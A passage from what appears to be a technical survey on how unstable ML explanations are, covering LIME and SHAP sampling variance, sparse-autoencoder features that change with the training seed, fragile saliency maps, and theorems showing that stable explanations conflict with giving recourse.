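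The output sets grow with a scale parameter, which gives a persistence diagram for every layer. Suppose the analyst could choose between two families of output sets, and each set in one family fits inside a set of the other once the scale increases by η. The two choices then give diagrams that differ by at most η at any layer. The bound doesn't grow with depth, because if one output set lies inside another, the activations that lead to the first are among those that lead to the second.

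This guarantee does not automatically apply to the computed diagrams. Paluzo-Hidalgo acknowledges that working backwards through a layer exactly is difficult or impossible in practice, because layers generally have no inverse. The usual approximation replaces connected pieces with clusters of data points, as Mapper does, and the theorem does not bound the error from that step.

Paluzo-Hidalgo also shows that if a flat boundary can separate two classes at some layer, there is a choice of sets for which the classes form disconnected parts of the complex. But disconnected parts don't prove that the layer has made the classes linearly separable. Two concentric circles can also form disconnected parts, although no straight line separates them.

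The theorem holds for one trained network with fixed weights, so it does not limit how much the diagrams could change after retraining.

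## Explanations that change when the method is run again

Many explanation methods use random numbers, so two runs can explain the same prediction of the same model differently. Some of this variation is sampling error, which shrinks as the method draws more samples. The rest remains because several explanations fit equally well, and the random seed determines which one the analyst gets. Fixing the seed makes the output repeat, but it does not reduce the sampling error or give a reason to prefer one of the equally good explanations.

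### Where LIME's variation comes from

LIME fits a linear model to randomly perturbed copies of the input. When the bank's model applies the 6-point penalty to every copy, a plain linear fit gives the same coefficients whichever copies it uses. If some copies avoid the penalty, the coefficients depend on how many do, so they differ from run to run.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured the variation on breast cancer data. They trained a random forest, which combined 500 decision trees, and picked one test case at random. LIME generated 1,000 synthetic points around it and selected the top five features. Over 100 repetitions, it selected only three features consistently, and their order changed.

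Part of this variation comes from the selection step. LIME usually selects features with the lasso, a regression that minimises

Σₜ (yₜ − β₀ − Σⱼ xₜⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yₜ is the model's output for copy t and xₜⱼ is the value of feature j in that copy. The second term is a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. As λ falls, features enter the fit one at a time. The next to enter is always the one most correlated with the residuals, the part of the output that the current fit leaves unexplained. When two candidates have nearly equal correlations, the random sample decides between them, and the choice affects every later step. The lasso also tends to select some irrelevant features early.

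Another source of instability is the kernel width σ, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces the instability of image explanations to small values of σ. LIME makes each copy of an image by replacing randomly chosen regions with a reference such as black. A copy with m regions replaced has weight exp(−m/σ²), which is exp(−16m) at LIME's default width of 0.25 for images.

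For an image with 20 regions, a typical copy has ten regions turned off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy with one region turned off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one region turned off, so a run with 1,000 copies will usually contain none of them.

Such small weights let a penalty dominate the fit. For images, LIME uses a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. It minimises

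Σ π(z) (f(z) − v·z)² + α‖v‖²,

where z runs over the copies, π(z) is a copy's weight and v is the list of coefficients. With a single region, the fitted coefficient is the unpenalised one multiplied by S/(S + α), where S is the total weight of the copies in which that region is on. If α is 1 and S is 10⁻⁷, the penalty shrinks the coefficient to a ten-millionth of its size. The explanation is then close to zero everywhere, and its ranking depends on which few copies happened to be nearest to the original.

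In one example from Tan and colleagues, two explanations of the same image had a Jaccard index (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) below 0.4, although each used 16,384 copies. Two lists of ten regions with five in common would have an index of 0.33.

More copies help in principle, because S grows while α stays the same. GLIME draws copies in proportion to their weights and then treats them equally. Each region stays on independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This version has the same limit as LIME but needs far fewer copies to approach it.

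The kernel width still affects how useful the explanation is. At σ = 0.25, this formula switches off each region with a probability of about one in nine million, so a thousand copies of a 20-region image would almost certainly all be identical to the original. The penalised fit would then give every region the same coefficient, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. At σ = 1, about 27% of regions are off in each copy, which allows the regions to be compared, but the explanation describes the model's behaviour further from the original image.

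### Choosing LIME's sample size

S-LIME uses the central limit theorem to decide how many copies LIME needs. At each step of the lasso, it takes the two candidates with the highest correlations, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂. These are averages over n copies, so for large n their difference is approximately normal, with a variance that can be written as s²/n. A second run would have an independent error of the same size, so the gap in one run differs from the gap in the other with variance 2s²/n. S-LIME accepts the leading feature only if

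ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α √(2s²/n),

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. If the test fails with p-value p, the algorithm calculates a larger sample size,

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²,

and starts again with n′ copies. Suppose α is 0.05 and 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.2. Then z_α is 1.64, z_p is 0.84, and the next attempt uses about 3,800 copies.

When a step passes the test, a new run of the same size should again rank the leading candidate above the runner-up with a probability of about 1 − α. This probability applies to a single step, so an explanation with five selected features and α = 0.05 could have up to a 25% chance of at least one reversal. The test also ignores every candidate below the top two. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the leader with all the others, but they did not use it in their experiments because the simpler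 one worked just as well. The formula also does not correct for repeating the test until it passes.

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the sample size. If two features are equally important near the input, no sample size is enough, and S-LIME stops at a maximum set by the analyst. The remaining variation then reflects a real tie in the model, and an accurate explanation would show the tie instead of ranking the features.

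### Sampling error in SHAP

The model, the input and the reference together determine a single correct set of SHAP values. Computing them exactly generally requires the model's score for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, so software usually works with a random sample.

In the bank example with the $70,000 reference applicant, a single random order gives income a value 3 points away from the exact −43, so the average over n random orders has a standard error of 3/√n, or 0.3 points after 100 orders. Income ranks first in every run because it leads the balance by at least 24 points in either order.

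The same square-root rule applies to KernelSHAP, a widely used version that samples subsets and estimates the values by regression. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proves that the variance of an unbiased variant is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and finds the same rate for the original in experiments on census, bank and credit data. Making the estimates ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the error of sampled KernelSHAP is approximately normal for large samples, and gives explicit constants that an analyst could use to calculate error bars.

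These are large-sample results. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that for a model with d features and bounded output, about d·log⁴d samples are enough for the usual 1/n term to dominate KernelSHAP's error. LeverageSHAP, which samples subsets more efficiently, needs about d·log²d. With all constants set to one and a hundred features, KernelSHAP needs about 45,000 samples and LeverageSHAP about 2,100, compared with about 10³⁰ possible subsets.

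There is a second source of randomness when missing features take their values from a reference population. Software often uses a random sample of that population, called the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed, ran KernelSHAP with five different backgrounds of 100 records, and compared every pair of runs. The results for one type of neural network were:

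| Data | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 6% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 43% | 49% |

The attributions themselves moved very little in straight-line distance. Rankings can still change when several features have similar values.

Explanations can change between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. The neural network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, the credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and no feature was in the top three more than three times.

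Explanations change less between runs when the background set is larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, the share fell to about zero with all 313 training records. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed with the full background. KernelSHAP still had to sample feature subsets there, because 16 features have 65,536 subsets and the budget was 1,024.

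Hwang and colleagues also tested a background made of 100 cluster centres. It gave nearly the same explanation on every run, but it changes the reference population. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from the explanation computed with the full training data, against 6% with random backgrounds. Repeated runs would not have revealed this error because they agree with each other.

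StableSHAP, a method in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), keeps sampling until it can keep the probability of an error in the top ranks within a chosen limit. In a test on 30 predictions of an income model, with 50 runs for each, its error rates stayed within limits of 10% and 20%, while ordinary sampling with the same total budget often exceeded them. StableSHAP controls sampling error for one trained model, but retraining the model can also reverse rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining reversed the ranking of one pair of correlated features in up to 48% of cases.

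### Sparse autoencoders trained with new seeds

A sparse autoencoder is a trained network, and its training starts from random weights. An analyst can therefore train a second autoencoder on the same activations from the same language model and get a different dictionary of features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the learned features differ between autoencoders. The features have no natural order, so the researchers matched them one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That corresponds to an angle of at most 46 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds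 of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

Two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, had 42% of their features in common. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, had 30% in common. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

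Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. An analyst who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the language model has no feature for those citations.

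Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and fewer active features per token (a word or piece of a word). Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the last of these in more detail. They trained three autoencoders with 8,192 features at each of three settings of k, the number of features allowed to be active at once. They called a feature stable if its decoder direction had a match in both of the other autoencoders. After a billion tokens, the results for Pythia-70M were:

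| Active features (k) | Stable features | Features that never activate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

At k = 256, only about 16% of the active features were stable, so the inactive ones do not account for the collapse. All runs used the same data order, which probably made their features easier to match, so the figures could be lower with reshuffled data. The figures are also not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who required the encoders to match as well.

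Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time at k = 64. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more reproducible, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

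The activations suggest that crowded features were matched to their true counterparts rather than to some nearby direction. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

### Subspaces that recur

When a feature fails to recur, the new autoencoder may have missed that part of the activations or divided it up differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations to find out which. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%. With 64 active features, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

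The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied a similar subspace in every run. The main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features in another run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. Knowing this subspace narrows down an individual feature only a little, because by one measure the unstable features of a run spread over about 60% of the available dimensions.

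The subspace can be reproducible even when the features are not. For example, the point (3, 1) in a plane is 3 steps along the horizontal axis plus 1 along the vertical, but it is also 2.83 steps along one diagonal plus 1.41 along the other. Both descriptions are exact and use two active directions, so a limit on the number of active features does not favor either.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial activations in 32 dimensions. They built each activation by adding together eight features from a known list of 100, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability on its own, but not that it causes all of the instability in real language models.

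Removing unstable features affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. A summary of the model's main behaviour therefore loses little if it leaves them out. The automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11% for stable features). Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, but an analyst looking for a rare behaviour might still be interested in one of them.

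Repeated training can also expose explanations that only look plausible. When autoencoders were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, they still produced features with high interpretability scores, but most of the stable features disappeared.

### How much of the seed dependence more training removes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove when two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge to the same features. There are four conditions:

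- Both runs have the same training objective.
- As the data grow, the average loss on the sample approaches its true average for every setting of the weights.
- Training gets close to the best solution for its data.
- The features are identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

More data helps with the second condition but cannot make the features identifiable. If every balance were one fifth of income, a million more of the bank's records would not show whether income or balance matters more.

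In practice, training on more data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction error at these sizes was already close to the reference autoencoder's, so a low error is poor evidence that the features would recur.

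But more training does not remove all the variation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Some of the remaining variation between seeds may come from imperfect training rather than equally good solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the training loss, which need not be equally good. A standard encoder also estimates all the coefficients in a single pass, which can be inaccurate. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) calculates the coefficients separately for each activation before every dictionary update, and finds more consistent dictionaries across seeds on language and vision models.

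Changing the objective can also help, because it gives the autoencoder a reason to prefer one solution to another. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, each with about 60 active features:

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features (TopK) | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learned activation thresholds (JumpReLU) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
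| Penalty on the size of activations | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The penalty on activations gives the most reproducible features but the least accurate reconstruction. In the plane example, it would distinguish between the two descriptions of (3, 1), since their coefficients add up to 4 and 4.24. This may partly explain why its features are more reproducible.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) penalised the squared weights instead. Across three seeds, the share of active features that recurred rose from below 2% to about 35%. But at one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained active, so the number of recurring features rose much less than their share, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

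If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, a penalty can make every run produce the same one. The runs then agree partly because of the penalty, so their agreement is not evidence that the language model uses those features.

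## Saliency maps and other attributions under small input changes

Gradient saliency is deterministic, but its map can change a great deal when the input changes slightly, even if the prediction stays the same. Researchers have found similar instability in LIME, SHAP and most other attribution methods they have tested.

### Why gradients move

The rate at which a gradient changes is a second derivative, or curvature. For a small change δ in the input,

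∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ,

where the Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the output f for every pair of input features. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere.

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z). A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. The gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the boundary, where a unit switches on or off. Take a model with two inputs:

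f(x, y) = 2x + y + ReLU(y − x).

At (0.505, 0.495) the ReLU is off and the gradient is (2, 1), so x ranks first. At (0.495, 0.505) the ReLU is on and the gradient is (1, 2), so y ranks first. Each input has changed by 0.01, and the output is 1.505 at both points.

The bank's model behaves the other way round: its score jumps at the penalty threshold, but its derivatives stay the same.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), turns the jump into a gradual change. The smaller β is, the more gradual the change:

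| Unit | Gradient at (0.505, 0.495) | Gradient at (0.495, 0.505) | Lipschitz constant of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | None |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1.73, 1.27) | (1.27, 1.73) | 50 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.52, 1.48) | (1.48, 1.52) | 5 |

The ranking still reverses with softplus, because the two scores are equal wherever x = y. But at β = 10 the scores are so close that an analyst who saw both numbers would consider them tied.

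### Close in value, far apart in gradient

The stability theorem for persistence diagrams needs no limit on curvature, because it depends only on how far apart two functions are in value. Functions that are close in value can still have completely different gradients. On the interval from 0 to 1, compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x).

The functions differ by at most 0.001, and so do their diagrams. But the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g ranges from −9 to 11. Doubling the frequency of the wave would roughly double that range, and the diagrams would still differ by at most 0.001.

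Closeness in value does limit the difference in slope if there is also a limit on curvature. Let h be the difference between two functions on the whole line, with |h| ≤ ε and |h″| ≤ K. Comparing h at x + t and x − t gives

|h′(x)| ≤ ε/t + Kt/2

for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives |h′(x)| ≤ √(2εK). For the wave, K is 100,000 and the bound is about 14, compared with an actual difference of up to 10. A ReLU network has no finite K at its kinks, so no bound of this kind applies there.

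### Image experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The last two methods compare the input with a reference image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes differences in activation backwards through the network.

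The researchers randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 range. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

This figure overstates the visible change. The overlap measure counts a pixel as lost even if its importance has only moved to a neighboring pixel, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Perturbations of the same size had much larger effects when they were chosen to alter the maps. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

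Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the number of input features. A unit in the first layer responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has d weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. Changing every input by ε can move the sum by as much as ε√d, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the worst case is nearly 400 times the typical one. For the much smaller images in CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 55, and the maps for those images were indeed more robust.

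Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tested whether a small change to an image could make its explanation map match that of another image. They tried 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

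They also proved a bound that links this behaviour to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, just as the steepest direction on a hillside is perpendicular to the contour line. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient can turn quickly while the output stays the same. For a network with softplus units, let n(p) be the gradient at p divided by its length. Then

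‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q),

where λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The gradient must not shrink to zero in the region, and the part of the surface inside it must be connected.

In the two-input example, the contour through the two points is two straight lines that meet at a kink, where the gradient turns by 37 degrees. The curvature there is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for the ReLU version. The bound can be weak even for a smooth network, because two nearly identical images may be far apart along a curved surface.

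Training can also reduce curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus units with penalties on large weights and on the Hessian. It shows an example in which the gradient map of a network trained this way stays approximately constant under small perturbations.

### A shift that leaves every prediction unchanged

Some attributions change even when the model's predictions stay the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The first used pixel values from 0 to 1. The second used the same values minus 1, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights, predictions and gradients.

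Gradient saliency therefore gave the same maps for both, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different ones. The bank could cause the same problem by recording income as the difference from $50,000 and adding 100 points to every score to compensate, so that no applicant's final score changed. For the refused applicant, who earns exactly $50,000, gradient times input would then give income an attribution of 0 instead of 100. The balance would keep its attribution of 4 and be listed as the main reason for the refusal.

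Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its reference, and the shift changes which image zero represents. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference had the same problem. With a black image as the reference, it gave identical maps for the original and shifted inputs, because the reference shifted along with the data. But this worked only because the shift was the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a checkerboard pattern to all the images, the black reference failed too.

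### Local Lipschitz estimates

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured instability by the same kind of ratio as Spannaus and colleagues: the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. For most data, they searched for the largest ratio among all inputs within a small radius, not just existing records. They tested LIME, SHAP, occlusion (which hides parts of the input and measures the effect on the output) and four gradient-based methods on tables of numbers and images of digits.

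They concluded that most of these methods were not robust, and that the perturbation-based ones were more prone to instability than the gradient-based ones. LIME was especially sensitive on digits. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image with a very different saliency map, even though the predicted class had almost the same probability for both images (0.7308 and 0.7307).

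These ratios are estimates, and a limited search can miss the largest one. The companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), limits the search to 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for other methods. At a kink, there is no largest ratio, because the ratio keeps growing as the points approach the boundary. In the ReLU example, the ratio is 100 for the two points given and 1,000 for points ten times closer to the boundary.

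Random sampling can also inflate the estimates for LIME and SHAP, for which the companion paper used 100 samples per explanation. If explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, two inputs 0.01 apart can have a ratio of 5 even if the model treats them identically. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be run-to-run variation that more samples would remove.

### Recent measurements

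Later studies restrict which input changes count. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, argue that random noise can produce records unlike any real data, on which a model may behave erratically. Instead, they make copies of each record, move them a small part of the way towards a typical record nearby, and keep only those with the same predicted class as the original. They then average the rank correlation between the original's explanation and those of the copies. The scores were higher than with random noise, which suggests that noise experiments overstate the instability an analyst would see on realistic data.

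Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, also required the model's confidence to change by no more than 0.05. The models detected attacks on networks of internet-connected devices, and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, explained their predictions. Explanations were most stable for a random forest. Those for XGBoost, which also combines many trees, kept a similar overall feature ranking but changed their top features more often. XGBoost was the better detector overall, and computing 5,000 explanations for it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 701 seconds for the random forest.

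*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that classify documents, label the words in them and answer questions about them. The steadiest method was attention rollout, which combines the weights that a network gives to different parts of its input, followed by raw attention weights, integrated gradients and occlusion. Occlusion was also the most faithful method, while attention rollout was not among the four most faithful and gave some of the least concise explanations.

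The stability ranking of the methods also depends on the data. Integrated gradients was relatively stable in this comparison and in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, but Vascotto and colleagues found it less stable on average than DeepLIFT and a third method on census data.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that equals 1 when small random noise leaves an explanation unchanged and falls towards 0 as the explanation becomes more sensitive to that noise. Gradient saliency on a linear model scores 1, as it should.

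### When the model itself has changed

An explanation should change if the model's reasons change. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that in their own results, saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. In the two-input example, the attributions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both exact.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who also wants to learn about the subject of the predictions needs an explanation that focuses on what the model uses consistently, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

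One way to separate the two causes is to check whether the model's internal activations have also changed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes an earlier proposal to divide the change in the explanation by the change in those activations instead of the change in the input. A large ratio would suggest that the explanation method caused the change in the explanation. But this test can fail at a kink. In the two-input example, the ReLU's output rises only from 0 to 0.01, so the ratio is large even though the gradient is exact.

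A more direct experiment is to make the same change to a feature at both inputs and measure the effect on the output. In the two-input example, lowering one input at a time reduces the output by these amounts:

| Size of the change | At (0.505, 0.495) | At (0.495, 0.505) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 for x, 0.001 for y | 0.001 for x, 0.002 for y |
| 0.1 | 0.11 for x, 0.10 for y | 0.10 for x, 0.11 for y |

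For changes of 0.001, the model's behaviour has reversed, so an accurate explanation must reverse too. For changes of 0.1, the two inputs matter almost equally at both points, so a claim that one matters twice as much as the other is wrong at both. The reversal then comes from using the gradient to answer a question about larger changes. The analyst must therefore decide what size of change the claim is about before running the test. For LIME and sampled SHAP, the analyst must also repeat the runs on each input to rule out sampling error.

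Dombrowski and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for images. When they recomputed the altered maps with smoother units in the network, the results were close to the original maps. This suggests that the network's response to larger input changes had stayed much the same, although its exact gradient had changed.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A stable map can also be uninformative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer separately, keeping the trained weights in the others. Randomising weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change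 substantially.

Gradient saliency changed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of the image. But guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps throughout. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also barely changed. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

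For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance was still similar. But when they also considered whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline came largely from the image, because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the reference.

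In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about what a zero looks like.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the weight-randomisation test. In a modified version of the test, with tasks designed to avoid this problem, guided backpropagation did as well as ordinary gradients. The original result is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation in particular, but it still shows that a map can look convincing and stay almost the same when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

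Stability under one kind of change also does not imply stability under another. In tests of six methods, Dombrowski and colleagues found that small changes to an image could make its guided backpropagation map resemble the map of an unrelated picture.

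## Proofs that stability conflicts with other aims

Better methods could remove some of the instability in saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, but not all of it. Several theorems show that no method can always be stable and also provide certain other things people want from an explanation, such as useful advice or a complete ranking of features. The theorems use different definitions of stability and different premises, so the ways around them differ too.

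### Advice that has to change direction

An explanation provides recourse when it tells someone, such as a refused applicant, what to change in order to be accepted. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution can both provide recourse to everyone who could use it and vary continuously with the input.

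They read an attribution as an arrow. A user at x can move a distance of at most δ, and T(x) is the set of points within reach that would satisfy the user. The attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

The arrow must point towards at least one change that would help, but it can have any nonzero length. If no change within reach would help, the arrow can be anything.

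Take the model f(x) = x² − 1, and suppose users want f(x) to be at least 0 and can change x by at most 1. They succeed if x is at least 1 or at most −1. A user at 0.1 can reach 1, which is 0.9 away, but not −1, which is 1.1 away, so the attribution must point right. For the same reason, it must point left for a user at −0.1. This holds however close the two users are to zero, so a continuous attribution would have to equal zero at x = 0. But a user at 0 can reach both 1 and −1, so the attribution there must be nonzero.

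The full proof places a similar function along a line segment in a space with any number of features. It covers every goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the move, apart from trivial cases. For each such goal, it shows that at least one model is problematic, but it doesn't show that all models are.

One of the paper's examples is a photo checker with the same structure as x² − 1. It accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Darkening the background would have helped one rejected picture, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same score. Following these scores would lighten or darken the whole picture, or leave it unchanged, so the contrast would stay the same.

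An attribution that points the wrong way at only one point can still give the wrong distance at nearby points. For x² − 1, the attribution φ(x) = x is continuous and points the right way for every user except one at exactly 0. However, a user at 0.01 gets an arrow of length 0.01 but needs to move 0.99.

Suppose instead that the attribution must state a move that is long enough, and that it has Lipschitz constant K. Let −b and a be the users closest to zero on each side who get advice that works. Their advice differs by at least (1 − a) + (1 − b), and they are a + b apart, so

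2 − (a + b) ≤ K(a + b), which gives a + b ≥ 2/(K + 1).

Everyone between them gets advice that fails. They make up at least half of the range of refused users when K = 1, at least a tenth when K = 9, and at least a hundredth when K = 99, so advice fails for more people as it becomes more stable.

### Recourse without the conflict

The problem does not arise for the bank's model. Suppose applicants can raise either their income or their balance by up to $6,000. The refused applicant, with $50,000 of income and a $4,000 balance, needs exactly $6,000 more of either one to qualify. For any applicant, an extra $6,000 of income adds at least as many points as an extra $6,000 of balance. The same advice, "raise your income", therefore works for everyone who can qualify this way.

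An explanation that always gives the smallest sufficient change would still jump. It would recommend raising income by $5,900 if the applicant had $100 more income, but raising the balance by $5,900 if the balance were $100 higher instead. This jump comes from the decision to report only the smallest change, which the theorem does not require.

Fokkema and colleagues also prove that recourse and continuity are compatible for continuous models whose accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The arrow from each user to the nearest accepted point then provides recourse. It also varies continuously, with Lipschitz constant 1, because moving two users to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. If users qualified between −1 and 1 instead of outside that range, everyone else would move towards the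 middle and no one would face a choice of direction. But few models used in practice have a convex accepted region.

The paper gives an exact condition for a single feature. Leaving aside users who already qualify, a continuous attribution exists if and only if the analyst can send some users left and the others right without the two groups touching. In the x² − 1 example, if users could move by only 0.9, those between −0.1 and 0.1 could not qualify, and the arrow could pass through zero among them. Once the limit reaches 1, that gap closes, so giving users more options can make a stable explanation impossible.

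Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of options instead of one, but whether this works depends on what the set contains. A list of only the directions within reach has two entries at x = 0 and one at x = 0.1 or x = −0.1, so an entry disappears abruptly as x moves away from 0. A list that also includes moves slightly out of reach is stable. For a user at x, it would contain a move right by 1 − x and a move left by 1 + x, and both distances change exactly as much as x does.

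Abstention is a weaker remedy. If the method gave no advice within 0.1 of zero, users who received opposite advice would be at least 0.2 apart. But people in that range who could have qualified would get no help, and the change from advice to no advice would still be abrupt.

### Rankings of correlated features

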